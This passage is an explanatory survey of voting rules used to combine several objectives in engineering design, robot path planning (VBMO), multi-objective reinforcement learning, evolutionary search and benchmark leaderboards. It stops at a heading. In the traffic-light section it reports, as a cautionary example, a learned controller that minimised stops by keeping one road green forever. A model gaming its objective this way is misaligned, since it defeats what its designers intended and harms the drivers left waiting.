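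Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged in one line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the farther they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons then never form a cycle, provided the number of voters is odd. But the same line must work for every voter, and three objectives that each minimise a different quantity may need three different lines. In the robot example, every objective is to minimise something, yet the majority comparisons still form a cycle.

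Gaertner gives a counterexample with four designs, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing power. Weight ranks them a, b, c, d, the ratio of power to weight ranks them c, b, d, a, and cost ranks them d, a, b, c. Then a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, each by two criteria to one. So the argument from single-peakedness fails in general, which leaves Scott and Antonsson with the argument about degrees.

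Maarten Franssen disputed that argument in 2005. He held that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing for several people, and that a design's physical characteristics do not determine how much anyone prefers it. For example, measuring that B uses 85 kilojoules more than A does not establish how much worse that makes B.

In *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013) argue that the parties were often discussing different problems. Some were discussing how to combine people's preferences, and others how to combine performances on criteria. The paper restates Arrow's conditions for performances and finds that the impossibility still holds, but points out that it applies only to methods that add things up. Franssen and Hazelrigg both criticised Stuart Pugh's method for comparing design concepts, which uses a table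 of marks for better, worse and the same, but Pugh told designers not to sum the marks.

Jacobs and colleagues' own example is less convincing. A team scores three concepts on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. On a five-point scale from "inadequate" to "excellent", concept A wins with 14 points to B's 13 and C's 11. If the team instead gives 3 points to the best concept on each criterion, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst, B wins with 9 to A's 8 and C's 7. The example compares two rules, range voting on a fixed scale and the Borda count, and only the Borda count violates independence. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the violation to the five-point scale as well, reasoning that unseen concepts must fill its gaps, but a concept can be excellent without any rivals on the list.

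### What measurement has to supply

Using measurements instead of ranks is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem if a rule compares two routes using only their own scores and each objective's zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose route A takes 100 seconds and route B takes 138. Moving the zero and changing the unit can turn these two numbers into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. Only their order stays the same, so the rule is again working from rankings and the theorem applies.

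The size of the gap between two routes on one objective is meaningful only when compared with another gap. The other gap can involve a third route on the same objective, which the independence condition rules out, or come from a different objective, which requires somebody to compare the two. Amartya Sen proved the corresponding result for people, that measuring the strength of preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless the measurements are comparable between persons.

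Seconds, kilojoules and metres do have a true zero, which opens another way out. Jacobs and colleagues note that the impossibility disappears for measurements of this kind if none is negative. For example, the robot could multiply each route's three figures and take the lowest product:

| Route | Time × energy × obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1,050,000 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 812,000 |
| D | 1,710,000 |
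| E | 400,000 |

Changing kilojoules to watt-hours divides every product by 3.6 and doesn't change their order, and removing a route doesn't affect the others. But B would win whatever its time and energy, because its distance near obstacles is zero and so its product is zero. E comes second. Multiplying also sets a proportional exchange rate, under which doubling the time is acceptable if it halves the energy. The operator still has to judge whether that rate is right.

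Common grades can also avoid Arrow's impossibility. Suppose the operator grades every route as good, middling or bad on each objective and ranks the routes by their median grade. With an odd number of objectives, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Under the limits used earlier for combined approval voting, A gets good, good and bad, so its median is good and it wins. The method assumes that "good" on time means the same as "good" on energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a closely related impossibility holds if the thresholds for grades may differ between voters in unknown ways.

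Scott and Antonsson are right if someone can say how a difference on one objective compares with a difference on another. Otherwise, Franssen is right. Jacobs and colleagues trace a similar disagreement to the same question of comparability. Ralph Keeney complained that many people, including Hazelrigg and Franssen, had misinterpreted Arrow's theorem, but his framework assumed that utilities are comparable and theirs did not.

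Jacobs and colleagues expect full comparability to be very rare in practice. Cheaper production can't make up for a part that is too weak to hold, and some people refuse to trade certain moral values. These are good reasons to turn some objectives into fixed requirements before the vote, but weaker reasons to doubt that an operator can compare 38 seconds with 85 kilojoules.

Normalisation doesn't make scores on different objectives comparable, because it "only shifts the comparability issue" to the normalisation procedure, as Jacobs and colleagues put it. Wolfert (2026) claims otherwise in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*. Starting from the principle that only differences between preference scores have meaning, Wolfert concludes that the one valid method is a weighted sum of z-scores, which express each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the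 average, though the weights still come from the decision maker.

One of Wolfert's examples is a choice between two jobs. Job A pays 50,000 euros and scores 15 for growth, while Job B pays 45,000 and scores 20. With weights of 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary, Job B wins. But normalising over two options removes the size of the gap here too, so Job B would win by the same margin if Job A paid 500,000.

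As with the robot's routes, the ranking also depends on which options are on the list. In another of Wolfert's examples, with four designs and three criteria, the third design scores −0.39 and the fourth −0.44. Deleting the second design and recalculating the z-scores reverses their order, with the fourth at −0.36 and the third at −0.43. Z-scores give every criterion the same spread, which makes the numbers easy to add but doesn't show that one standard deviation of cost matters as much as one of functionality.

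### Equal votes and copied objectives

All three rules treat their voters alike. Fairness requires this when the voters are citizens, but not when they are objectives, and Franssen thought that cases where all objectives matter equally "would rather be the exception".

Equal treatment also makes the result depend on how somebody divided the operator's concerns into columns. Entering an objective twice is enough to change the winner:

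| Objectives counted | Range voting | Borda count | Approval, fixed limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each once | A | B | C |
| Time twice | A | A and B tie | C |
| Energy twice | A | A and D tie | C |
| Obstacles twice | B | B | C |

Counting one objective twice doesn't change the approval voting winner here, but only because C meets all three limits. Without C, A and B tie at two approvals each, so counting energy twice elects A and counting obstacles twice elects B.

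An operator can easily count an objective twice by accident by splitting its column. Suppose the operator divides metres near obstacles into metres near walls and metres near people, and every route's distance happens to split equally between them. Normalisation stretches each half to the full range from 0 to 1, so both new columns match the old one and obstacles get two votes. A weighted sum with a fixed weight per metre would not change, because the two halves add up to the original distance.

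Duplicating an objective can make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. If closeness to obstacles is counted three times alongside time and energy, it has three of the five votes and decides every majority comparison.

Gaertner suggests that a designer who thinks one objective deserves more influence can use this by counting it more than once or, better, by adding a closely related objective, which avoids the question of weights. But counting an objective twice gives it a weight of two. Adding a related objective gives it some extra weight that nobody has calculated, so an explicit weight is easier to check.

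If a rule adds measured scores, each objective's weight has to change with the scale used to measure it, as swing weights do. Munda contrasts this with rules that count only which objectives favour an option, where a weight can express importance whatever the units. An operator who decides that safety is "twice as important" has therefore set a weight for a rule that counts objectives, but not for one that adds scores.

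### Merging, grouping and correlation

An engineer who suspects that objectives overlap can merge them, for example by adding metres near walls and metres near people back into a single total with one vote. This works well when both measure the same harm. If a metre near a person is worse than a metre near a wall, however, someone has to decide how much worse before adding them, and voting was supposed to avoid that kind of weighting.

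Grouping keeps the columns separate but gives each group one vote. If the operator treats time and energy as "efficiency" and obstacles as "safety", and averages the normalised scores within each group, B wins with 1.36, against 1.18 for C and 0.98 for A. Another operator might group energy with obstacles, because an empty battery and a collision can both strand the robot, and leave time as "service". A then wins with 1.48, while B and C each get about 1.17. The columns are the same in both cases, and neither grouping is obviously wrong.

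The computer could instead detect overlap from the figures and give less weight to correlated objectives. One simple scheme divides each objective's vote by the sum of its positive correlations with all the objectives, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If the obstacles objective appears twice, each copy gets half a vote, so the duplication has no effect.

But the scheme also changes the weights when no objective has been copied. For the original five routes, time and energy have a correlation of 0.31, so each gets about 0.76 of a vote, while obstacles keep a full vote. Range voting then chooses B instead of A, by 1.55 to 1.49. Adding F, a route so slow and wasteful that nobody would choose it, raises the correlation to 0.97, and the scheme then treats time and energy as nearly the same objective.

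Even a stable correlation between two columns would not show that they measure the same harm. They may measure separate harms with a common cause. Driving faster, for example, raises the risk to both pedestrians and passengers, and a planner should still count both risks. The figures look the same in either case, so the planner has to know what each column measures.

### Who can manipulate the result

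Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report their rankings honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, drops that assumption. It covers rules that choose a single winner from any set of rankings and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the result, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

Suppose the time column in the robot's Borda count belonged to a person who wanted the fastest route. The honest ranking is A, B, C, D, E, and B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If this person submits A, E, C, D, B instead, A still has 7, B falls to 5, and C, D and E have 6 each. A now wins because the person falsely ranked E, the slowest route, as the second fastest.

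The theorem matters much less when measured objectives are the voters, but the people and programs involved may still favour certain options. They can influence the result by choosing the objectives, as the copied columns show, or by proposing options. Near-copies of A helped A in the Borda count, but exact copies of B would hurt B. Each copy adds 2 points to A, which beats it on two objectives, but only 1.5 to B, which ties with it on all three. With three copies, A wins 13 to 12.5.

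They can also report false figures, sometimes about a route that has no chance of winning. Under range voting with a relative scale, A wins with 1.95. If someone reports that E takes 310 seconds instead of 200, the time scale stretches and C wins with 1.96. The figures for A and C haven't changed, so an inspector who checked only the leading routes would find nothing wrong.

With fixed anchors or fixed approval limits, a false figure for E changes only E's own total. A dishonest supplier can still promote its own route by understating the route's energy use, but that is the route an inspector would check. Independence is therefore useful when objectives are the voters, apart from Arrow's reasons for requiring it. The protection lasts only while the anchors stay fixed, because anyone who can set them after seeing the routes can also steer the result.

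### The three rules compared

In the table, a relative scale runs from the worst option present to the best, and a relative threshold is the average of the options present. Fixed scales and thresholds are set independently of the options present. Fixed scales also extend beyond their anchors, so extreme values still count.

| Property | Range voting, relative scale | Range voting, fixed scale | Borda count | Approval voting, relative thresholds | Approval voting, fixed thresholds |
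| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never puts a dominated option first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it can tie for first | No, it can tie for first |
| Independence of irrelevant options | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | No | No | No, but never elects a Condorcet loser | No | No |
| Rescaling that leaves the result unchanged | Linear | Linear, if the anchors are converted too | Any that keeps the order | Linear | Any that keeps the order, if the thresholds are converted too |
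| Effect of an exact copy of an option | None on the other options | None on the other options | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | None on the other options |
| Effect of an exact copy of an objective | Doubles its weight | Doubles its weight | Doubles its weight | Doubles its weight, but can't unseat an option that passes everything | Doubles its weight, but can't unseat an option that passes everything |

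## Voting inside planning and search: methods and experiments

So far, a search has supplied the robot's routes and a vote has then chosen among them. A planner must do both, and its search method determines which options are available to the vote. VBMO, Korpan's path planner, runs one search per objective and votes on the results. Other methods vote on every action the robot takes, or on which candidate solutions an evolutionary search should develop further.

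### VBMO: one path per objective

VBMO works on a graph whose points are places and whose edges are moves between them. Every edge has a separate cost for each objective. The planner then takes four steps:

1. For each objective, find the path with the lowest total cost on that objective, ignoring the others.
2. Add up the costs of every path found on all the objectives.
3. Normalise the totals on each objective so that the best path gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
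4. Choose one path by range voting, the Borda count or combined approval voting.

The searches use A*, a standard algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining cost to explore the most promising partial paths first. Range voting chooses the path with the lowest total because the normalised scores are costs. In combined approval voting, the best path under each objective gets +1, the worst gets −1 and all others get 0.

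Korpan illustrates the vote with six plans, each of which is the best on the objective with the same number:

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Range total (lowest wins) | Borda points | Combined approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 26 | **2** |
| P2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | **1.8** | 27 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | **28** | 1 |
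| P4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.1 | 20 | −2 |
| P5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 21 | −1 |
| P6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 24 | −1 |

P2 wins under range voting because it is close to the best on every objective except objective 5, where it is the worst. P1 wins under combined approval because it is the best on two objectives and the worst on none. The Borda points follow an unusual convention in which tied plans share a rank and no rank is skipped after them. With half points for ties, P3 still wins, by 20.5 points to P2's 17.5.

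For the delivery robot, VBMO would find A as the fastest route, D as the one that uses the least energy and B as the one that stays clear of obstacles. It would never find C, which won under approval voting. Among A, B and D, range voting chooses A. The other two rules produce a three-way tie because each route is first on one objective, second on another and last on the third, which gives it 3 points under the Borda count and 0 under combined approval.

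### Game maps and New York roads

Korpan tested VBMO on 156 maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, with 50 random pairs of start and target on each. The comparison method, "Weighted", ran A* once on the plain sum of the objectives' costs. Each of the three experiments used three objectives. Two were the same throughout: distance, which was 1 for a straight move and 1.414 for a diagonal one, and a fixed cost per move. The third was a random cost in the first two experiments and safety in the last. Safety gave a move a higher cost when few free squares surrounded it.

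| Fixed cost and third objective | VBMO score | Weighted score | Maps where VBMO did significantly better | Maps where it did significantly worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, and random from 1 to 20 | 0.904 | 1.235 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.5, and random, either 1 or 2 | 0.855 | 0.536 | 0 | 151 |
| 1.5, and safety | 0.47 | 0.73 | 118 | 2 |

The VBMO scores are for range voting, and lower is better. The last row combines Korpan's averages for three groups of maps. In the first experiment, the Borda count scored 0.920 and combined approval scored 0.924, so the choice of voting rule made little difference.

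The first experiment mostly shows the effect of adding costs measured on different scales. A random cost between 1 and 20 averages 10.5 per move, while the other two costs are close to 1, so Weighted mainly minimised the random cost. The evaluation measure also favoured VBMO because it was the path's total normalised cost, which range voting minimises over the paths on its list. When the costs were of similar size, the plain sum won easily, even on that measure.

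Distance and the fixed cost per move are nearly the same objective, so the shortest path started with almost two of the three votes. In the first experiment, it won 76.9% of the range votes and more than 88% of the votes under each of the other rules. The path with the lowest random cost won less than 0.5% under any rule.

The third experiment is harder to explain. Judging by how open the maps were, a typical move had a safety cost between 1 and 2.5, so the units were again similar, yet VBMO won on most maps. Korpan examined the structure of the maps and found no obvious reason. Good paths may differ little in length, in which case normalising would turn a detour of a step or two into a large penalty on two of the three objectives, while Weighted would still select the detour if it was safer.

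The road network of New York has 264,346 junctions and 365,050 roads. (The paper's table swaps these two figures, but its average of 2.8 roads per junction fits only this order.) The data include distance and travel time, and Korpan added other costs:

| Objectives | VBMO | Weighted | Significantly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, time, fixed cost of 10 | 1.12 | 1.05 | Neither |
| Distance, time, fixed cost of 2,000 | 1.05 | 0.78 | Weighted |
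| Distance, time, fixed cost of 20, random from 1 to 20 | 1.27 | 1.43 | VBMO |
| Distance, fixed cost of 20, random from 1 to 20 | 0.93 | 1.81 | VBMO |
| Distance, fixed cost of 1,000, random from 1 to 37,000 | 0.92 | 1.04 | VBMO |

The second row is the one where the costs are similar in size, because a fixed cost of 2,000 is close to the average distance and time per road. The plain sum won again there. VBMO's largest win came in the fourth row, where distances were so much larger than the other costs that they almost entirely determined Weighted's choice.

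VBMO was faster than Weighted on the game maps, taking 0.175 seconds versus 0.717 in the first experiment, 0.396 versus 0.831 in the second and 0.121 versus 0.732 in the third. On the New York roads, it took about 3 seconds versus 3.5 with three objectives, and the times did not differ significantly with four. These times are surprising because VBMO runs A* once per objective, while Weighted runs it only once on the same graph. The gap may be partly due to the estimate that guides A*, or to the code.

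### Why the plain sum could win

On the 151 maps, VBMO could return only one of three paths, each at an extreme of the Pareto front, and Korpan suggests this is why it scored poorly. Weighted could return any path that minimises its sum, including a compromise that is not the best on any single objective. Range voting is itself a weighted sum, so the result can't show that summing the objectives is better than voting.

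The restriction is most severe with two objectives. The list then contains two paths, each with a normalised cost of 0 on its own objective and 1 on the other. All three rules tie, so VBMO picks a path at random, as it would between D and B if the only objectives were energy and obstacles.

As a remedy, Korpan suggests adding planners that minimise weighted sums of the objectives, which would add compromises to the list, but notes that someone would then have to look for good weights. For the robot, a planner with equal weights only finds A again. With weights of 1 per second, 2 per kilojoule and 2.1 per metre, it finds C, which has a total of 514 against 518 for B and 520 for A. C would still not win the vote among A, B, C and D. A still wins under range voting, A and B tie under the Borda count, and all four routes tie at 0 under combined approval.

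VBMO's short list of paths helps a robot explain its choice, because the robot can compare the chosen path with each losing one. It can say, for example, that another path was shorter but less safe. Korpan and Susan Epstein first used the method in 2021 to let a robot explain its plans in plain language.

### Can VBMO choose a dominated path?

Korpan proves that range voting never selects a dominated plan, and says that similar proofs trivially cover the other two rules. This is true of the Borda count but not of combined approval. Suppose four searches return these plans:

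| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Combined approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| P3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| P4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each plan is again the best on its own objective, as VBMO requires. P2 dominates P1 because it costs less on objective 3 and the same on the others. But both fall between the best and worst plans on objective 3, so combined approval scores them equally there and they tie for first. A program that takes the first plan in a tie would return P1. Removing dominated plans before the vote would prevent this.

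The proof also covers only the plans on the list, while the paper claims that the winner is on the Pareto front of all possible paths. A path that VBMO never found may dominate the winner if several paths tie for best on an objective. For example, a robot moving ten squares across and three up on an open grid needs seven straight moves and three diagonal ones, in any of 120 orders. All 120 paths have the same length and number of moves, but some may pass closer to obstacles than others. A* returns one of them without checking its safety. Breaking ties in each search by the remaining objectives would solve this.

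The guarantee also depends on A* finding the best path for each objective, which it does reliably only if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. On the game maps, the estimate was the straight-line distance. This could be too high in the first experiment, because a diagonal move covers a distance of 1.414 but had a fixed cost of 1. Korpan gives this as another possible reason for the poor results.

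### Voting on every action

In 2017, Bentz Tozer, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani used voting Q-learning, in which the objectives vote on each move instead of on finished routes. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and updates the estimate after each move. With several objectives, each estimate becomes a list of numbers, one per objective, so the best action is no longer obvious.

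The agent could choose among the undominated actions, but with many objectives almost every action is undominated, so the choice becomes nearly random. Thombre (2018), in *Multi-objective Path Finding Using Reinforcement Learning*, sets out how voting replaces this step:

1. Each objective turns its estimates for the available actions into a ballot.
2. A voting rule picks the action.
3. The agent takes it and receives one reward per objective.
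4. A second vote finds the best action in the new state, and the agent uses that action's estimates to update those of the action it has just taken.

Tozer's dissertation, *Many Objective Sequential Decision Making* (2018), tests the approach on problems with two to six objectives and compares it with methods based on Pareto dominance. It concludes that certain voting rules let an agent find several optimal policies (rules for what to do in each state) without an expert's help. Korpan objects that the 2017 method needed hundreds of training runs and was tested only on an artificial 10-by-20 grid with four obstacles.

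Thombre compared five rules on an even smaller 5-by-5 grid with six objectives: reaching the goal without hitting obstacles, few steps, distance from an adversary, little time, little fuel and a good signal from a tower. Each rule had 30 training runs of 1,000 trips. The Borda count, Copeland's rule (which counts the majority comparisons an action wins) and negative voting (in which each objective votes for or against one action) performed about equally well. Approval voting took longer per trip, and plurality, in which each objective votes only for its top-ranked action, took longest. The order was similar when the signal reward depended on chance.

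This is weak evidence about conflicting objectives, because three of the six objectives hardly conflicted with each other. In the part of the grid between the start and the goal, every square used exactly one unit each of steps, time and fuel, so half the voters agreed on the short routes. The time per trip in seconds also depends on both the length of the route and the computer's speed, but plurality is the simplest of the five rules to compute, so its slowness probably came from longer routes.

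Voting on each action has a deeper problem that a larger grid would not remove. Under the Borda count or range voting, a single vote on complete routes never picks a dominated one, but a series of votes on actions can produce one. For example, the three trips that left the robot worse off on every objective under range voting could instead be three junctions on one route. Each turn would win its vote by two objectives to one, but the robot would end up with a route dominated by the one it would have followed by turning the other way each time. Perfect estimates of future cost wouldn't help, because the rest of the trip can have the same cost whichever way the robot turns.

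Chance events add another difficulty. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong when Q-learning keeps a separate value for each objective and chooses actions with a formula that combines them. Replacing the formula with a vote leaves at least one of the same problems, because the ballots reflect only future outcomes. A robot that has nearly emptied its battery through bad luck gets the same ballots as one with a full battery, unless the state includes the battery level.

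### Letting drivers set the weights

The people affected by a traffic light can vote on how much each objective should count. In *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023), Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo trained a separate neural network for each objective, such as few stops or short waits. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching a simulated junction vote for the objective they want the light to pursue for everybody. The controller either follows the majority or weights each network by its objective's share of the vote, then takes the action with the highest weighted score.

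Korecki and colleagues give an example of why fixed objectives can be dangerous. A traffic-light controller that minimised only stops learned to keep one road green forever, because the cars on the other road then stopped just once. If drivers can vote, those stuck at the red light can switch their votes to shorter waits. They report that voting gave better overall results on speed, stops and waiting.

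Before adding the networks' values, the controller normalises them with a softmax, which turns each network's values into positive numbers that add up to 1. When there are only two actions, this keeps some information about how much better one is than the other, which scaling by the range does not. But the result still depends on the units. If a green light for the north-south road saves 6 seconds of waiting, the softmax gives the two actions 0.998 and 0.002. If the same saving is recorded as 0.1 minutes, it gives them 0.525 and 0.475, and the waiting-time network loses most of its influence.

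### Ranking infinitely many policies

The Borda count scores each option by how many other options it beats, but a robot that may choose its actions at random has infinitely many policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore measures a volume instead of counting options. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A policy's rank under an objective is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that do worse on that objective.

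The volumetric Borda count finds the share of other policies that each policy beats on each objective, and the policy with the highest sum of these shares wins. Under approval voting, each objective approves the policies that beat at least a chosen share of the others, such as 90%. Alamdari and colleagues treat the voters as people, each with their own reward function, but the mathematics is the same when each reward function represents an objective. As with ordinary ranks, changing an objective's units doesn't affect the result.

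Suppose the robot makes one decision among A, B and D, and may choose at random with any probabilities. Its possible policies form a triangle whose corners are always choosing A, always choosing B and always choosing D. A is the fastest corner and D the slowest, so A ranks above all the other policies on time and D ranks above none. B's time is 58% of the way from D's to A's. The policies with the same average time as B lie on a line from corner B to the point 58% of the way from D to A on the opposite side, so 58% of the triangle's area is on the slower side of the line. B is therefore faster than 58% of the policies, which gives it a rank of 0.58 on time, equal to its normalised score.

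The same holds for the other objectives, so A gets 1.94, B gets 1.58 and D gets 1.10, the same scores as under range voting on these three routes. The ordinary Borda count had them tied. Ranking by volume recovers some of the measurements that ranking by position discards, because the mixtures fill the gaps between the routes. The result also no longer depends on which policies a search found. But the shape of the solid still depends on the actions available, so adding a bad action can change the winner.

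If approval requires beating at most about 37% of the volume, a policy that everybody approves always exists, and an algorithm can find one efficiently. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding such a policy becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist, once approval requires beating more than seven eighths. They suspect that computing the Borda count winner is also NP-hard but do not prove it. In practice they approximate the ranks and use software for optimisation with whole-number variables.

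They tested the rules on the monitoring of five simulated warehouses, only one of which an inspector can visit at a time. The voters disagreed about which warehouses mattered, and their penalties for incidents had different scales. These are the results for five voters who each cared about one warehouse:

| Rule | Inequality between voters (Gini index) | Geometric mean of voters' returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
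| Raise the lowest rank as far as possible | 0.019 | 0.536 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Approval, top 10% | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| Approval, top 20% | 0.123 | 0.519 |
| Raise the lowest raw return as far as possible | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Largest sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 |

The sum did badly because one voter had almost no influence on it. But it added raw returns on different scales, as Weighted did in the first game-map experiment, and the comparison did not include a sum of normalised returns. Equality is also a better standard for people than for objectives. An operator has no reason to prefer a route merely because it scores equally well on time and energy.

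*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares voting rules on very large sets of written statements. It uses a fairness standard called the proportional veto core, under which, for example, 20% of voters can block 20% of the options. Apart from a rule designed to meet this standard, the Borda count came closest to meeting it, ahead of Schulze's method, instant-runoff voting and plurality. The same order appeared in data on real preferences.

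Other work on policies with several rewards avoids ranks. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of averages controlled by a single number, $p$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean. As $p$ falls, the lowest value has more influence on the result, until only the minimum counts. The operator chooses one number instead of several weights, but the rewards must first be positive and on comparable scales.

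### Choosing a shortlist

A planner can also treat objectives as voters without using their votes to make the final choice. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) treats the options on the Pareto front as candidates and selects a few for a person to look at. The shortlist is meant to represent the options left out, and the objectives serve only to measure how much the options differ. Most elections with several winners aim instead to satisfy the voters.

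One established measure, uniformity, makes the two most similar options on the shortlist as different as possible. Another, coverage, keeps every omitted option close to one on the list. Both can drop an option from the list because it has improved, since the improvement may bring it closer to another option. Boehmer and Wittmann therefore propose directed coverage, which counts only what the person loses by not seeing an option. If higher values are better, it chooses the shortlist $S$ that minimises

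$$\max_{a} \min_{s \in S} \sum_i \max(a_i - s_i,\, 0)$$

For each omitted option $a$ and listed option $s$, the sum measures how far $a$ outperforms $s$ on the objectives where $a$ is better. The formula finds the smallest sum for each omitted option across all listed options, then takes the largest of these values.

Suppose a second, a kilojoule and a metre each count as one unit. If the robot shows its operator only one route, directed coverage selects C. C's largest loss to another route is 80 units, to A, which is 40 seconds faster and uses 40 kilojoules less. The largest loss is 100 units for A, 123 for B and 142 for D. For a shortlist of two, directed coverage selects A and C, while uniformity selects B and D, the two routes that differ most.

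The formula still depends on weights, because it adds gaps on different objectives. If a metre counts as only half a unit, A replaces C as the single route, since A's largest loss is 50 units and C's is 80. But poorly chosen weights do less harm in a shortlist than in a final choice, because the operator still sees several routes and makes the decision.

Boehmer and Wittmann show that finding the best shortlist is easy with two objectives but NP-hard with three, under all three measures. If every objective is pass or fail, an efficient algorithm exists for any fixed number of objectives, because $d$ objectives can distinguish at most $2^d$ kinds of option. In tests on 19 standard fronts, shortlists chosen for uniformity or coverage typically scored more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the best possible shortlist. The options' average quality differed by at most about 7%.

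*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a method that learns the user's preferences interactively while searching for routes, rather than holding a vote or presenting a finished shortlist.

### Evolutionary search

Researchers were using rank sums in search long before these methods. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and creates new ones by mutating or combining them, with better candidates producing more offspring. When there are several objectives, a voting rule can decide which candidates are better in every generation, choosing parents rather than a final winner.

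Bentley and Wakefield compared six ways of ranking candidates in 1997. In one test, the candidates were numbers, the first objective was best at 0 and the second at 2, and the best compromise with equal weights was 1. Dividing the first objective by 1,000 moved the average result of the plain weighted sum from about 1 to about 2, so the first objective had almost no effect. Rank sums and sums of normalised scores were much less affected by the change.

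They then doubled the importance of the second objective, which should have moved the best compromise to 1.33. The plain sum averaged 1.38. Normalising by the best and worst values seen so far gave 1.31, and normalising by those in the current population gave 1.66. The rank sum gave 2 every time. Bentley and Wakefield found that even the smallest increase in one objective's weight made that objective dominate the other completely, which they called counterintuitive.

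This happens because the objectives rank the candidates on a two-objective front in opposite orders, so unequal weights always favour one end of the front. With three or more objectives, the rankings need not be opposite, so this result is not a reason to reject weighted rank sums in general.

Corne and Knowles returned to rank sums in 2007 because the usual algorithms performed poorly with many objectives. Those algorithms selected undominated candidates first, which does little to separate candidates when nearly all of them are undominated. Average ranking, which is equivalent to the Borda count, can still rank them.

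Corne and Knowles tested the methods on two sets of problems. In one, the methods had to find a tour of 30 cities given 5, 10, 15 or 20 different tables of distances, with each table serving as an objective. In the other, they had to order 30 jobs from several customers on one machine, with each customer's delays serving as an objective. Corne and Knowles also varied how strongly the objectives conflicted. They ran each method 20 times per setting and counted one method as better than another only if it won at least 17 of the 20 comparisons.

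On the tours, average ranking among undominated candidates beat every other method in 19 of the 20 settings. The exception had 20 objectives in strong conflict, and no method there did better than choosing parents at random. Summing ratios, a form of range voting that takes its scale from the current population, did worse than random choice in 14 settings and never beat it. A method based on majority comparisons did fairly well with five objectives, but with ten it did worse than random choice. Its comparisons often formed cycles, which left most candidates with the same rank. The results for the machine schedules were similar, though fewer differences were significant.

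These comparisons measured how well each method covered the Pareto front. Each run kept an archive of up to 100 undominated solutions, and one archive beat another if it covered a larger share of the other's solutions. An archive covered a solution if it contained one at least as good on every objective. Corne and Knowles did not test whether the candidate with the best average rank was a good one to build or drive. They suggest that sums did badly because they concentrate the search on compromises near the middle of the front. Bentley and Wakefield had recommended summed ratios for much the same reason, since they wanted the search to settle on a few acceptable compromises.

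## Ranking AI models on many tests and training them on several rewards

Developers compare AI models on collections of tests called benchmarks, and a leaderboard combines the scores into one ranking. Here the models are the options, the tests are the objectives, and the scores serve as votes. Suppose the robot's operator wants a language model to take instructions from customers and has tried models K and L on five tests, with model M to be added later. Each score is the percentage of correct answers.

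| Test | K | L | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading addresses | 92 | 90 | 60 |
| Following instructions | 85 | 82 | 70 |
| Answering questions | 78 | 77 | 50 |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Reading maps | 40 | 62 | 45 |
| Average | 71.0 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

L has the higher average because its leads of 15 and 22 points outweigh K's leads of 2, 3 and 1. Averaging is range voting on the tests' own scale. That scale is fixed, since every test runs from 0% to 100% whichever models take it, so adding M doesn't change K's or L's average. But nobody chose the scale so that a point in arithmetic would matter as much as a point in address reading. A test has a lot of influence if the models' scores on it are far apart, and almost none if nearly every model passes.

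The main alternative is the mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. This is the Borda count divided by a constant. With $n$ models, $m$ tests and a Borda total of $B(x)$, the mean win rate is

$$W(x) = \frac{B(x)}{m(n-1)}$$

K beats L on three of the five tests, so K leads by 60% to 40%. Then a third model, M, is added. L beats M on every test, so nobody would choose M, but M beats K on arithmetic and maps. K now wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and L wins 7, so L leads by 70% to 60%, although neither model has changed. Rescaling each test so that the worst model present scores 0 and the best scores 1 would produce the same reversal. K would lead 3–2 before M is added, and L would lead 4.7–3.0 afterward.

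Win rates also give a nearly solved test the same weight as any other. K's one-point lead in answering questions counts as much as L's 22-point lead in reading maps, although the one-point lead may be due to chance.

### Re-ranking old leaderboards

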